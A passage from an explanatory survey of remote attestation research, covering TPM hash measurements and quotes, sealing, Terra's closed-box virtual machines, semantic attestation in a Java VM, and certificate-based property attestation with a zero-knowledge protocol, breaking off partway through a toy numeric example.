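# Property-based and semantic attestation: research on proving what a computer's software does

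## How a TPM attests software, and what a hash leaves out

In remote attestation, a computer (the platform) gives a distant party (the verifier) signed evidence about its own state. The verifier asks for this evidence and then decides whether to trust the platform. For example, the operator of a computing grid may want to know that nobody has tampered with a machine before sending it work.

Personal computers usually attest their software with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that is often a separate chip. An industry consortium called the Trusted Computing Group writes the TPM specification. The TPM stores hashes of the software that the computer loads, and signs them on request. A hash is a short value computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Researchers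 call this method binary attestation because it reports which binaries (executable files) a computer has loaded.

Verifiers usually want to know how the software behaves, such as whether the platform keeps one process from reading another's memory. A statement about behaviour like this is called a property, and many different sets of software may satisfy it. From 2004 onwards, several research groups published ways to attest properties, under names such as property-based attestation and semantic remote attestation. Most of these methods still ultimately rely on hashes, so this section begins with the older, hash-based mechanism.

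### From power-on to quote

Measuring a program means hashing it and recording the hash before running it. *Property Attestation* (Poritz, Schunter and colleagues, 2004) describes the sequence on a PC. A small block of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, makes the first measurement and passes control to the rest of the BIOS. The BIOS measures the boot loader and then starts it. The boot loader measures the operating system, which measures the other components it loads. Applications can join this chain of trust if the operating system supports it, but the specifications at the time covered the boot only as far as the boot loader.

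The measurements go into Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs) inside the TPM. Software cannot set a PCR directly, as Osborn and Challener (2013) explain. It can only send the TPM a measurement *m*, and the TPM then extends the register:

new PCR value = H(old PCR value ‖ m)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means that the TPM joins the two values end to end. If the register starts at zero and three programs load in turn, it ends up holding H(H(H(0 ‖ m1) ‖ m2) ‖ m3). This single value represents the whole sequence, including its order. If the third program is malicious, its hash was already in the register before it ran, and it has no command to remove that hash. It can extend the register further, but to restore an innocent value it would have to find an input that hashes to that value. The registers that record the boot are reset only when the machine restarts.

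A PCR value alone is hard to interpret, so the platform also keeps an ordinary log that names each component and its hash. The log needs no separate protection, because anyone can recompute the extensions from it and check the result against the PCR. These logs are long. For example, strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* reproduces a log from an Ubuntu machine with 136 entries that went into PCRs.

The attestation itself is a short exchange:

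1. The verifier sends the platform a fresh random number.
2. Software on the platform passes the number to the TPM and requests a quote.
3. The TPM signs the PCR values together with the random number, using a key that it alone controls.
4. The platform returns this signed quote, along with the log.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, replays the log against the PCR values, and compares the resulting configuration (the set of software on the platform, as its hashes record it) with a list of configurations that it accepts.

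The random number prevents a compromised platform from replaying a quote it obtained while it was still clean. The verifier uses a certificate for the signing key to check that the key belongs to a genuine TPM.

The TPM ensures that the record shows any bad software that runs, but this procedure doesn't stop the software from running. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) therefore treats the TPM as separate from the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the system's security policy to hold. The TPM lets an outsider judge whether that base has been compromised. The verifier still has to trust some parts, including the first measuring code and the TPM itself, because their misbehaviour would leave no trace. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) also noted that on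 the platforms then available, an attacker could observe or modify the traffic between the processor and the TPM.

### Sealing

The same registers can also protect data, through a process called sealing. *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, by Sadeghi and Stüble, describes how a remote party encrypts the data together with the configuration it requires, so that only the TPM can decrypt them. When software on the platform later requests the data, the TPM decrypts the package and releases the data only if the required configuration matches its current PCR values. A film distributor could use sealing to make a film playable only on machines that have booted an approved player and operating system, and a company could protect its documents in the same way.

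### Hash functions then and now

The early papers assume SHA-1, a hash function with a 20-byte output, because the data structures of TPM 1.2 allowed no other. TPM 2.0 allows many hash functions. For PCs, the December 2025 release candidate of version 1.07 of the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025) forbids SHA-1 and makes SHA-256, SHA-384 and SHA-512 mandatory. It requires the PCRs to support SHA-256 and SHA-384. The consortium has since published version 1.07, and its *Errata for TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2026) does not change these rules.

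The general TPM 2.0 specification reached version 185 in March 2026. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026), it adds ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, for uses that include signing quotes. Stronger hashes and signatures make the evidence harder to forge, but they don't resolve the objections researchers raised in 2004, because a SHA-384 hash carries no more information about what a program does than a SHA-1 hash did.

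### The objections of 2004

In 2004, three groups argued against binary attestation, and their objections overlap a good deal. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz of the University of California, Irvine, wanted a trusted virtual machine to check programs on the verifier's behalf. Poritz and colleagues at IBM's Zurich laboratory, and Sadeghi and Stüble at Ruhr University Bochum, preferred to have third parties certify which configurations have which properties.

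Haldar and colleagues' first concern is that a program's identity doesn't establish how it behaves. In their example, a verifier who learns that a machine runs Outlook 5.1 has not learned whether the program follows any security policy, since it may have bugs or be malicious by design. The verifier expects good behaviour because the vendor promises it, and the cryptography only ties that promise to the vendor and the program. The Trusted Computing Group's own architecture document defines trust as an expectation of behaviour and bases that expectation on the identity of components. The verifier must already know which measurements belong to trustworthy code. Both accept that someone has to infer behaviour from the hash, but Haldar and colleagues object that the verifier does so on trust, without any check of the code.

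A second difficulty is that a PCR describes a program only at the moment of loading. If an attacker takes over a running server through a programming error, the server's file on disk has not changed, and neither has its measurement. A quote taken an hour after the break-in can be identical to one taken an hour before. Sadeghi and Stüble state that the design works only if nobody can maliciously overwrite the platform's state after startup. They thought this hard to achieve with the operating systems of the day, which attackers could manipulate through security bugs or by altering memory that the system had swapped out to disk. Haldar and colleagues add that attestation happens once, at the start of a conversation, and conveys nothing about the input a program is working on. Knowing more about what each hash means would not help, because even a perfect evaluation of the code as loaded cannot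 show whether an attacker has since altered the running process.

Patches also add to the number of possible configurations, because vendors release them often and users install some and skip others. If a system has 20 optional patches and a user may install any subset of them, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible configurations, and a twenty-first patch would double that number. Haldar and colleagues also point out that users may apply patches in any order. If every order produced a different binary, the same 20 patches would yield about 6.6 × 10^18 binaries. Chen and colleagues note that compiler options and software versions multiply the number further.

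The size of this problem depends on what the verifier compares. If each of the 20 patches replaces a different file, the verifier can use the log to check the files one by one, and a list of 40 hashes (for the old and new versions of each file) covers all of the roughly one million configurations. This method fails when several patches alter the same file. It also assumes that acceptable parts always make an acceptable whole, which is risky for security because two components that are harmless separately can be unsafe together. A verifier who doesn't make that assumption has to evaluate every configuration.

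Haldar and colleagues expected that the server's list of approved software would always lag behind the software in use, and that clients might delay installing patches to stay on the list. A scheme meant to improve security would then encourage people to run code with known holes. When someone finds a flaw in an approved program, verifiers keep accepting the program until they next check a list of revoked certificates, and checking one at every attestation would be slow.

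The verifier also learns far more than it needs. Poritz and colleagues observe that the Trusted Computing Group had worked to protect anonymity with Direct Anonymous Attestation, a protocol that lets a TPM prove it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is. A full list of the machine's software partly defeats this protection, because if a million configurations are possible, a particular one may be rare enough to identify its owner. Sadeghi and Stüble worry more about attackers, who would get an exact inventory of the platform without having to probe it.

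The commercial objection drew on the public controversy of the time. No verifier can evaluate every operating system at every patch level, so it will approve a few mainstream configurations and refuse the rest. Sadeghi and Stüble name Linux, OpenOffice and WINE (a program for running Windows software on other systems) as likely to be refused, and imagine content providers and large operating-system vendors colluding to shut rivals out. Poritz and colleagues argue more mildly that a list of hashes specifies particular implementations, and puts a competitor's product at a disadvantage even if it is more secure. This was a forecast about a technology not yet in wide use, and Sadeghi and Stüble grant that most complaints about trusted computing were speculative. They note that many banks already supported only one operating system, and many websites only one browser. Attestation would remove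 the workarounds for such restrictions, because a rival program could no longer pass itself off as the approved one.

Sealing has these problems too. After a security patch changes the PCR values, the TPM will not release data sealed to the old ones. Restoring a backup on a different computer fails for the same reason, even if the new machine is just as secure. Sealing also adds a new problem, because an application vendor could seal documents to its own program so that, for example, Microsoft Word files would not open in OpenOffice.

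On current Linux systems, a planned update need not cause the loss of data that Sadeghi and Stüble described, provided an administrator prepares for it. The UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, a reference list of how Linux software uses the registers, recommends PCR 11 for tying a TPM policy to a specific kernel image, so a new kernel means a new value. The registry also notes that the values measured from the image should be easy to calculate in advance, which lets the administrator prepare for the new value before updating.

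### Where a list of hashes is enough

Poritz and colleagues concede that binary attestation can be practical and efficient where configurations are stable. Their example is a company network whose managed devices all have, or should have, one of a few configurations. If the administrator installs the 20 patches on every machine in a fixed order, there are only 21 possible configurations, from no patches to all of them, and any other value in a quote is a reason to inspect the machine. Privacy and openness may not be problems either, since the company chose the software and knows what it is. Haldar and colleagues make a similar concession for cash machines and other closed systems.

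Most of the 2004 objections therefore apply to using binary attestation between strangers on open networks. The objection about time also applies within a company, because an attacker can take over a running process on a company laptop without changing the laptop's boot measurements.

### Three ways to establish a property

All three groups wanted the platform to attest properties when the parties are strangers. Sadeghi and Stüble informally describe a property as an aspect of a platform's behaviour with respect to some requirement, such as strictly separating processes from one another or having built-in measures that conform to privacy laws. Two platforms with no software in common can share a property, and a patch does not necessarily change it. But although a TPM can compute a hash by itself, it cannot determine whether processes are isolated, so someone or something else has to establish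 that before the platform can attest it.

In 2006, Chen and colleagues sorted the possible methods of attesting properties into code control, code analysis and delegation. Under code control, a trusted component on the platform forces the software to satisfy the property. Their example is SELinux, an access-control system for Linux. The platform attests both that SELinux is running and which policy it enforces, and the verifier infers from the policy what the other programs can do. Under code analysis, the attesting component examines the program itself, either to derive its properties or to check properties that someone claims it has. Proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a machine-checkable proof of its safety, falls into this category, as does the analysis that Haldar and colleagues proposed. Under delegation, the platform proves that a third party has certified the property,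 and both the platform and the verifier must trust that third party.

Each of these approaches still relies on hashes. The verifier needs to know that the SELinux on the platform is genuine, and Chen and colleagues class Haldar and colleagues' proposal as a hybrid because the virtual machine that does the analysis must itself undergo binary attestation. Chen and colleagues' own protocol uses delegation, and it also needs the TPM to provide the measurements that a certificate must match.

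## Attestation through a trusted virtual machine: Terra and semantic remote attestation

A virtual machine is software that behaves like a computer, so other programs can run inside it. It can isolate those programs from the rest of the platform and monitor what they do. Two early attempts to improve attestation each relied mainly on one of these abilities. *Terra* (Garfinkel, Pfaff and colleagues, 2003) used virtual machines to isolate a program and identify it separately from everything else on the platform. Haldar and colleagues (2004) used a virtual machine to examine the program and report on its behaviour.

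### Open and closed boxes

Terra combines two kinds of computer. The maker of a games console or a cash machine controls all the software on it, so it can keep that software simple, and other systems can make assumptions about how the device behaves. A PC runs almost anything, but its operating system may have millions of lines of code and does little to keep programs apart, so an attacker who takes over one program can often take over the whole machine. Garfinkel's Stanford dissertation, *Paradigms for Virtualization Based Host Security* (2010), describes in detail how Terra offers both kinds on the same hardware.

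Terra's central component is a trusted virtual machine monitor, a thin layer of software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. Each virtual machine resembles a real PC closely enough to run an unmodified operating system. Some are open boxes, which the owner uses like an ordinary PC. Others are closed boxes, which hold software from an outside supplier such as a bank or a games company. Nobody with access to the computer, including its owner, can read or alter the contents of a closed box. The monitor enforces this by using the hardware's memory protection and by encrypting or integrity-checking the data the box keeps on disk.

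The owner still controls the machine's resources through a separate management virtual machine, which allocates memory and disk space and starts and stops the boxes. The management machine can withhold resources from a closed box or switch the box off, but the owner could already stop the box by unplugging the computer. The owner may also boot a different monitor, though verifiers will accept attestations only from monitors they trust.

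The supplier of a closed box chooses everything inside it, including the operating system. Garfinkel suggests that a voting program might need little more than startup code, while an online game might run on a stripped-down version of Windows or Linux. The monitor can be small too. Disco, an earlier research monitor, had 13,000 lines of code.

### Two chains of certificates

Terra attests a closed box with a chain of certificates. The tamper-resistant chip certifies the firmware, which certifies the boot loader, which certifies the monitor, which certifies the box. At each step, the upper component generates a key pair and passes the public key to the component below, which signs a certificate containing that key and a SHA-1 hash of the upper component. The box's hash covers the parts that should stay the same, such as program code, and leaves out data that changes with use.

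In Garfinkel's example, a home banking program, Quicken, connects to a bank's server. The server checks that a trusted authority certified the hardware and has not revoked the certificate, then compares the hashes in the chain with its list of approved software. The two sides agree on a session key in the same exchange, because otherwise a malicious user could wait for the attestation to finish and then reboot the machine into other software.

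This chain identifies the running image only by its hash, and a bank can't reasonably keep track of the hash of every version of Quicken. Terra therefore adds a second chain, in which a certificate authority certifies the software vendor and the vendor signs the hash to identify the image, for example as version 4.3 of Quicken. The makers of the firmware, boot loader and monitor can identify their own components in the same way.

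Vendor certificates also make patches easier to handle, because the vendor can issue a new certificate with each update. Optional patches are harder. Garfinkel speculates that a vendor could certify a base image together with any selection from a list of patches, and the monitor would sign a statement of which variant is running. With 20 optional patches, one certificate could cover about a million configurations, but the vendor would be vouching for many that it had never tested.

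Terra still attests hashes. The second chain attaches a name and version to a hash, but the bank must infer from these how the program will behave. Terra does reduce the amount of software the bank has to judge. On an ordinary PC, almost any program might interfere with the banking software, so the bank has to consider everything the machine has loaded. With Terra, it considers only the firmware, the boot loader, the monitor and one box. The owner's browser and games can run in an open box, and the bank doesn't need to know about them.

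Some objections to binary attestation apply to Terra as much as to a plain TPM. An attacker who controls the open box can't reach into the closed one, but the attestation wouldn't show a later break-in through a bug in the closed box's own program. Garfinkel also worried that vendors would use attestation to shut out competitors, and called for technical and legal protections against this.

### Hashing a large box

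A closed box may include a whole operating system, and hashing it takes time. OpenSSL's SHA-1 implementation took over 8 seconds to hash 1 GB on a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4, not counting the time to read the data from disk. At that rate, hashing a 4 GB image would delay startup by more than half a minute.

For small boxes, Terra can use ahead-of-time attestation. The monitor reads and hashes the entire box before starting it, then keeps it in physical memory so that nobody can tamper with a copy on disk. This method doesn't work well for large boxes, because the monitor has to check any part it moves to disk and later reads back.

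Garfinkel and colleagues introduced optimistic attestation for large disk images. The supplier divides the image into blocks and lists a hash for each. At startup, the virtual machine monitor attests to the listed hashes without checking them against the disk. It then checks each block when the virtual machine first reads it, and halts the machine immediately if the block doesn't match its hash.

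The list of hashes can become large. A 4 GB image in 4 kB blocks has 1,048,576 blocks, and at 20 bytes per SHA-1 hash the list takes up 20 MB. The monitor must check this list against a single overall hash before using any of it. A Merkle tree, which arranges hashes in layers so that a program can check one block without reading the whole list, would shorten the startup but add work later, and the prototype did not need one.

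In optimistic attestation, the verifier accepts a signed statement about blocks that the monitor has not yet read. This is safe if the monitor works correctly, because no altered block can then reach the running program. With ahead-of-time attestation, one corrupted bit prevents the box from starting, whereas with optimistic attestation the box runs until it reaches the damaged block and then stops. Garfinkel points out that a power cut can stop a box just as suddenly, so its designer should plan for sudden stops anyway.

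### Trusted Quake

To test the design, the Stanford group put Quake II, a multiplayer shooting game with a long history of cheating, into a closed box. The box boots directly into the game and gives the player no way to edit its files. Each copy attests itself to every player's or server's copy it contacts and accepts only copies of the same version. Terra lets a box get its own hash from the monitor, so the game can compare that hash with the one in another machine's attestation. After attestation, the copies exchange keys and use them to encrypt and authenticate the game's traffic.

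Garfinkel gives boot times averaged over five runs:

| Method | Time to boot |
|---|---|
| No attestation | 26.6 seconds |
| Ahead-of-time attestation | 57.1 seconds |
| Optimistic attestation | 27.3 seconds |
| Optimistic attestation with encryption | 29.1 seconds |

Ahead-of-time attestation more than doubled the boot time, while the optimistic method added 0.7 seconds. Once the game was running, the researchers noticed no difference from ordinary Quake in a virtual machine, though this was a subjective impression.

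Trusted Quake blocks several common ways to cheat. Players can't read network traffic to find their opponents, alter it to improve their aim, or edit the game's 3D models so that opponents show up from farther away. The person running the server can't secretly favour a friend.

Other forms of cheating remain possible. One of Quake's own commands displays the number of models on the screen, and a rise in that number can reveal that an opponent is about to appear. Another simulates a slow network connection and lets a player hang briefly in mid-air. Both commands are part of the genuine game, so a copy with the correct hash includes them. Attestation proved that everyone was running the same Quake without proving that the game was fair. Players can also attack the network, or sit next to each other and compare screens.

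The prototype ran on VMware GSX Server and Debian Linux, and Garfinkel says neither is secure enough for a real trusted monitor. The group did not emulate the security chip, build a secure user interface, or solve the problem of untrustworthy device drivers. Garfinkel also warns that the cheap tamper-resistant hardware of the time would deter only the least resourceful attackers.

A second application used a closed box to control other software. When a visitor connected a laptop to a company network, a closed box on the laptop filtered its traffic. The company could verify the filter without evaluating the visitor's operating system, because any packet that reached the internal network had passed through the filter. A visitor could still bypass the box and flood the isolated network outside the company's gateway, but could not reach the internal network without a working filter.

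### Checking a program from inside a Java virtual machine

The visitor's filter establishes something about how a laptop behaves without identifying the programs that produce that behaviour. Haldar and colleagues made establishing behaviour in this way the main purpose of attestation, and they objected that Terra still relied on signed hashes.

Their virtual machine, which they called a TrustedVM, runs programs in a portable format such as Java bytecode, the intermediate code that a Java compiler produces, whereas Terra's imitates a PC. Bytecode is easier to analyse than ordinary machine code because it retains much of the program's structure, including its data types and the relations between its classes (the units into which programmers divide Java code). The virtual machine also has complete control over the program's execution, so it can monitor the program as it runs.

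In semantic remote attestation, the verifier sends a request to an attestation service in the TrustedVM. The request can include code that performs the check. The service runs this code within the limits of the platform's security policy and returns a signed result. A verifier might require one of the program's classes to extend a restricted interface that forbids arbitrary network connections. The verifier might also ask about the program's current state or its input, which a hash of the program file can't reveal.

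Haldar and colleagues built two prototypes. The first addressed a weakness in Gnutella, a file-sharing network whose members believed each other's messages without checking them. An attacker could direct a flood of traffic at a victim by falsely announcing that the victim's machine had popular files. The researchers modified Java's standard network code to capture outgoing messages from a similar, simpler protocol. A small program called a protocol watcher, which the verifier supplied, then made two checks:

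- If the client announced its presence on the network, the address in the message had to be its own.
- If the client claimed to have a file that someone was searching for, the file had to exist on its machine.

The watcher examined a client's messages rather than its code, so it could check any client that used the protocol, even one written without attestation in mind. The checks were fairly narrow. A file with the right name but worthless contents would pass, and the researchers had not yet written a watcher for messages that travel through several machines.

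In tests between two computers on a 100 Mbps network, 5,000 message exchanges took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds, and 10,000 took between 18.5 and 20.8 seconds, with or without the watcher. The checks were simple, and sending messages across the network took most of the time. The watcher added very little delay, but the timings don't measure how well it would resist a client designed to evade it.

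The second prototype was based on the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, in which volunteers' computers look for prime numbers of the form 2^n − 1. The project's server gives the most demanding calculations to the fastest machines and simpler ones to the slowest. Volunteers used many clients, which varied in speed and accuracy, and even the same client could give slightly different results on different hardware.

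In the prototype, the server sent the TrustedVM a set of tests. One timed a fast Fourier transform, the step in the calculation that takes the most computing. Others checked the accuracy of the sine and cosine functions that the transform uses, and whether the platform's arithmetic followed the standard for double-precision numbers. The server could then choose suitable work for each machine and estimate how reliable its answers would be. Because these tests measure a machine's capabilities, a client could pass them all and still send back invented results. The project would still need to have a second machine repeat important calculations, as it already did.

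### The software underneath

The TrustedVM and the layers beneath it still need binary attestation. Haldar and colleagues also included Java's standard libraries in this attestation, because an attacker could replace the standard security manager with a weaker one without changing the virtual machine.

This may shorten the verifier's list of approved software, since one Java virtual machine can run many applications without the verifier needing a hash for each. But operating systems, virtual machines and libraries also need patches, and the list must be updated to match. The verifier must also trust a lot of code. Terra was designed to keep large general-purpose operating systems out of the trusted computing base, whereas the Java prototype depends on the operating system beneath it. Running the TrustedVM in a closed box with a minimal operating system would reduce this dependence.

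The researchers had no trusted hardware, so the operating system issued the first certificate in their chain. An owner who modified the operating system could have forged everything above it. The researchers expected no conceptual difficulty in extending the chain down to a security chip, and later researchers ran checks inside protected hardware. The 2004 prototypes show only that a virtual machine can perform such checks and sign the results, not that a verifier could trust those results if the machine's owner were hostile.

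### How much a check can establish

A verifier that compares hashes needs only a list of them, but semantic attestation requires someone to write a check for each property. Haldar and colleagues wanted a systematic language for requesting these checks but had not yet developed one. They also found few existing analyses that would interest a remote verifier, because researchers had mostly designed analyses to protect a computer from programs that arrive over the network. A remote verifier is instead concerned that the computer's owner may be running a program that misbehaves towards others.

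In a blog post titled *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Stefan Bechtold (2005) thought the idea promising for the policy disputes around trusted computing, but doubted that a virtual machine could supply all the information a verifier might need. He thought a more important limitation was that the method works only for Java and similar languages. The paper largely acknowledges this limitation, describing native code as too low-level for the analysis and stating that some of the TrustedVM's functions need a platform-independent format.

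Even when a program is in a suitable language, watching it run can't establish every property. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) explains that a monitor can't predict a program's future steps, or the other ways it might have run, from the steps it observes. The Gnutella watcher can report that a client has sent no false address so far, and if it also blocks false messages, it can rule out that misbehaviour in future. But it can't determine in general whether a program leaks secrets, because that depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. Haldar and colleagues named this kind of property, information flow, as a promising candidate for attestation. The TrustedVM would have to analyse the code to establish it.

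Rice's theorem sets a mathematical limit on code analysis. It concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning the output the program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof supposes that a procedure could decide some property P, and that a program which runs forever on every input lacks P. (If such a program has P, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let G be any program that has P. To find out whether an arbitrary program A halts on a given input, one could write a new program that runs A on that input, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like G. The new program has P if A halts; otherwise it runs forever and lacks P. The procedure could therefore decide whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible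 in 1936.

The theorem allows many useful checks. *Rice's Theorem*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of checking whether a program halts within five steps, which only requires running it for five steps. The TrustedVM's check that one class extends another is also decidable, because it concerns the program's text. A procedure may also succeed on many programs even though it can't handle every one.

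Baldan et al. (2021) extended the result to some properties of how a program works, such as how its running time grows with input size. They also proved that, for the properties they study, any decidable test that flags every program with the property must also flag infinitely many programs without it. If the property is a type of dangerous behaviour, an analysis that never misses a dangerous program must therefore raise false alarms about infinitely many harmless ones. A cautious verifier would have to turn away some honest users, or ask them to rewrite their programs in a form the analysis can handle.

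Haldar and colleagues partly answered this by letting trust vary by degree. A comparison of hashes either passes or fails, but a TrustedVM can report which properties it confirmed and which it could not. The verifier can then lower its trust in the program without ending the session. They hoped this would make it possible to add attestation gradually to protocols such as HTTP, which assume that clients are untrusted. The approach suits the prime search because the server can give easier work to a machine it trusts less, or have another machine repeat its calculations. It would help less with a bank transfer, which the bank must eventually make or refuse.

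## Certificates that link a configuration to a property

The other two proposals of 2004 rely on human evaluators, who can establish properties that automatic analysis cannot if they have enough time with the software. A certifier evaluates a configuration in advance and signs a property certificate, a statement that configuration S has property P. During attestation, a component matches the TPM's measurements to a certificate, and the verifier learns that the platform has P without learning S. The designs differ mainly in which component does the matching and who has to trust it.

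### The IBM verification proxy

Poritz and colleagues gave the job to a verification proxy, a program that stands between the verifier and the platform. It carries out an ordinary binary attestation with the platform and reports only properties to the verifier:

1. The verifier sends the proxy a random 160-bit number, the public key of the TPM it is asking about, and a trust policy listing the certifiers and software directories it believes.
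2. The proxy forwards the random number to the platform over an authenticated channel. The platform continues only if it trusts this proxy with its configuration.
3. The platform obtains a quote from its TPM.
4. The platform sends the quote and the log to the proxy over a confidential channel.
5. The proxy reconstructs the configuration and looks for property certificates from the certifiers in the trust policy.
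6. The proxy signs a reply containing the original request and the properties it found, and sends it to the verifier.

The verifier sees no hashes of the platform's software, so it must trust the proxy to report honestly. The platform's owner must trust the proxy to keep the configuration secret. A company could run the proxy on its firewall to hide the details of its employees' machines from outsiders. If only a few approved versions of the proxy exist, the verifier can check the proxy by binary attestation. A microkernel (a very small operating-system core) could also run the proxy in a separate compartment of the attested machine, and the verifier would receive hashes for that compartment only.

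Properties can still reveal information about the configuration. If the trust policy accepts certificates from only one software vendor, a positive answer reveals that the platform runs only that vendor's software. A platform set up to protect this information would refuse to answer under such a narrow policy.

Some of the properties that Poritz and colleagues had in mind also go beyond what a TPM can support. One is running an edition of SuSE Linux that had passed evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing security products. Another is that a server farm will very probably be available around the clock. Availability depends not only on software but also on power supplies, network links and staff, about which the PCRs hold no information.

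### Eight requirements and four designs

Sadeghi and Stüble began with an ideal component that could work out a configuration's properties by itself, and set eight requirements for it. Three concern the reliability of the claims: the component attests only certified configurations, the participants can detect a certifier's misbehaviour, and the certifier can revoke a type of TPM that someone has broken. Three more protect the owner: verifiers can't learn or favour particular configurations, they can't link two attestations, and the user controls which properties the platform attests. The two practical requirements are that sealed data should stay accessible after a change that preserves the platform's properties, and that any additions to the hardware should be simple.

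They conceded that determining the properties of a real configuration was "difficult, if not impossible," so they replaced the ideal component with certificates and sketched several ways to use them.

A modified TPM could do the matching itself. The platform would give it the required property, a property certificate, the certifier's public key and the verifier's random number. The TPM would check the certificate and compare the configuration in it with the PCRs. If both checks passed, it would sign the property and the random number. Verifiers already trust the TPM, so they wouldn't have to trust anything new on the platform, but the chip would cost more. The TPM would also need a way to reject revoked certificates. Short validity periods would help, though Sadeghi and Stüble found that solution unsatisfying.

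Another design uses group signatures, which let any member of a group sign for the group without revealing which member signed. The group's public key represents a property, and each private key represents one configuration that has it. The certifier seals each private key to its configuration, so a platform can use the key only while it is in that configuration. The certifier can revoke a configuration by excluding its key from the group, and can add keys for new configurations.

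If the TPM cannot be changed, a trusted attestation service can do the matching in software. The service proves its configuration to the certifier by binary attestation, and the certifier certifies a signing key for it. The service then answers requests for properties. The verifier must trust both the service and the operating system beneath it, so Sadeghi and Stüble wanted the service to run on a minimal security kernel rather than Windows or Linux.

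In the last design, the verifier no longer has to trust that software. The platform proves mathematically that its TPM has signed a configuration for which a valid certificate exists. The owner still has to trust the software not to leak the configuration, but a dishonest program can't produce a false proof. Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a full protocol in 2006.

### Sealed data after an update

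Certificates can also help when an update makes sealed data inaccessible. Bechtold (2005) noted in *Property-based Sealing* that critics such as Ross Anderson had also raised this problem. Sadeghi and Stüble proposed adding an update function to the platform's trusted software. It transfers a sealed key to a new configuration only if the user supplies a certificate stating that the new configuration has the same properties as the old one.

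Both men then worked on the problem with Kühn, Kursawe and colleagues in *Secure Data Management in Trusted Computing*. Their software version, an update manager, calculates the new PCR values and reseals the data before the update. It must be able to recover from a power cut partway through. It can reseal only the data that the current configuration can open, which makes updates to the BIOS or boot loader awkward.

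They therefore proposed a new TPM command, TPM_UpdateSeal, which would work whatever configuration the machine was in. The command takes the sealed data and a certificate stating that two configurations offer the same security. It checks the signature, the identity of the certifying authority, and whether the certificate covers the configuration to which the data is sealed. If all three checks pass, it reseals the data to the new configuration. The owner chooses the authority when creating the key, and a content provider who distrusts that authority can decline to use the key. The command does not check whether the certificate has been revoked, so an owner could use an old certificate to move data into a release since found to be insecure.

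In Kühn and colleagues' property-based sealing, a content provider seals data to an arbitrary value that represents a property and matches no real machine. An authority certifies that a particular configuration has the property, and the TPM uses this certificate to convert the data for that configuration. Ten releases of an operating system would need ten certificates, whereas certifying every possible upgrade from an older release to a newer one would take 45.

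The provider and the authority must still agree on what the property means. Kühn and colleagues kept this manageable by requiring the trusted computing base only to run a policy checker securely. The provider writes this checker and attaches it to the data, so the provider's own code enforces any more complicated rules.

### Proving that a certificate exists

In the 2006 protocol of Chen and colleagues, the certifier can go offline once it has published its certificates. Its public key consists of an RSA modulus n, which is the product of two large secret primes, and the numbers R0, R1, S and Z. The configuration and the property are each represented by a 160-bit number, cs and ps. To issue a certificate, the certifier picks a random prime e and a random number v, and computes A so that

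Z = A^e · R0^cs · R1^ps · S^v mod n

The certificate is (A, e, v). Anyone who knows cs and ps can check the equation, but finding A requires taking an e-th root modulo n, which is feasible only for someone who knows the secret primes.

Showing this certificate to the verifier would reveal the configuration, so the protocol hides it with two cryptographic tools. A commitment ties someone to a number without revealing the number. A zero-knowledge proof shows a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the steps below, the host is the part of the platform outside the TPM, P is a large prime, and g and h are public numbers.

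1. The verifier sends a fresh random number.
2. The TPM picks a random number r and computes the commitment C = g^cs · h^r mod P. It signs C together with the verifier's random number and one of its own, then gives the host C, r and the signature.
3. The host disguises the certificate by picking a random w and replacing A with A · S^w and v with v − we. The certificate equation still holds because the extra powers of S cancel.
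4. The host proves in zero knowledge that it knows values satisfying both the certificate equation and the commitment equation, with the same cs in each.
5. The verifier checks the proof and the TPM's signature on C.

The fourth step prevents a platform running malicious software from pairing its TPM's correct commitment with a certificate for a different, harmless configuration. The host adds a random mask to a multiple of cs and sends the sum to the verifier. The multiplier comes from a hash that also covers the masked equations, so the host can't choose it freely. The verifier puts the same sum into both equations. Except with negligible probability, both hold only if the host used the same configuration in each.

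Chen and colleagues proved the protocol secure, assuming that two calculations are infeasible. The discrete logarithm assumption is that nobody can feasibly recover x from g^x mod P. The strong RSA assumption is that nobody without the secret primes can feasibly find a root of a given number modulo n, even if they can choose which root to find. The proof also treats the hash function as if its outputs were random.

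Under these assumptions, a platform can't produce a valid attestation unless a genuine TPM reports its actual configuration, and the verifier can't work out which of the certified configurations the platform has. The theorem assumes that the TPM reports accurately, and it doesn't cover whether the certificate is correct, so an attestation still passes every check if the certifier overlooked a security hole.

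Unmodified TPMs of the time could not run the protocol. According to Chen, Löhr and colleagues (2008), in *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party*, the chips could do all the necessary arithmetic, but the specification had no command for committing to a stored configuration and signing the result. Manufacturers would have had to add one to the firmware, because users can't program it.

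### Checking for revoked configurations

When someone finds a flaw in a certified configuration, the certifier can add it to a list of revoked ones. The verifier doesn't know the platform's configuration and so can't look it up. Instead, the host has to show that its configuration is not on the list. For each revoked value cs_j, both sides compute

G = C / g^cs_j mod P

The host then picks a random number β and sends

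D = h^(rβ) · G^(−β) mod P

If cs_j is the platform's own configuration, the powers of g cancel in G, the powers of h cancel in D, and D equals 1. Otherwise D equals g^(β(cs_j − cs)), which is almost never 1. The host must also prove in zero knowledge that it computed D from the same r as in the commitment, because without this proof it could send any number.

Small numbers show how this works, though they offer no security. Let P = 23, g = 3, h = 2, cs = 5 and r = 7. Then 3^5 and 2^7 both leave a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, and C = 13 · 13 = 169, which leaves 8. The verifier can't tell from C = 8 that the configuration is 5, because configuration 4 with r = 4 would give the same result. If β = 3, then h^(rβ) = 2^21 = 12 mod 23, and D is 12 divided by G^3:

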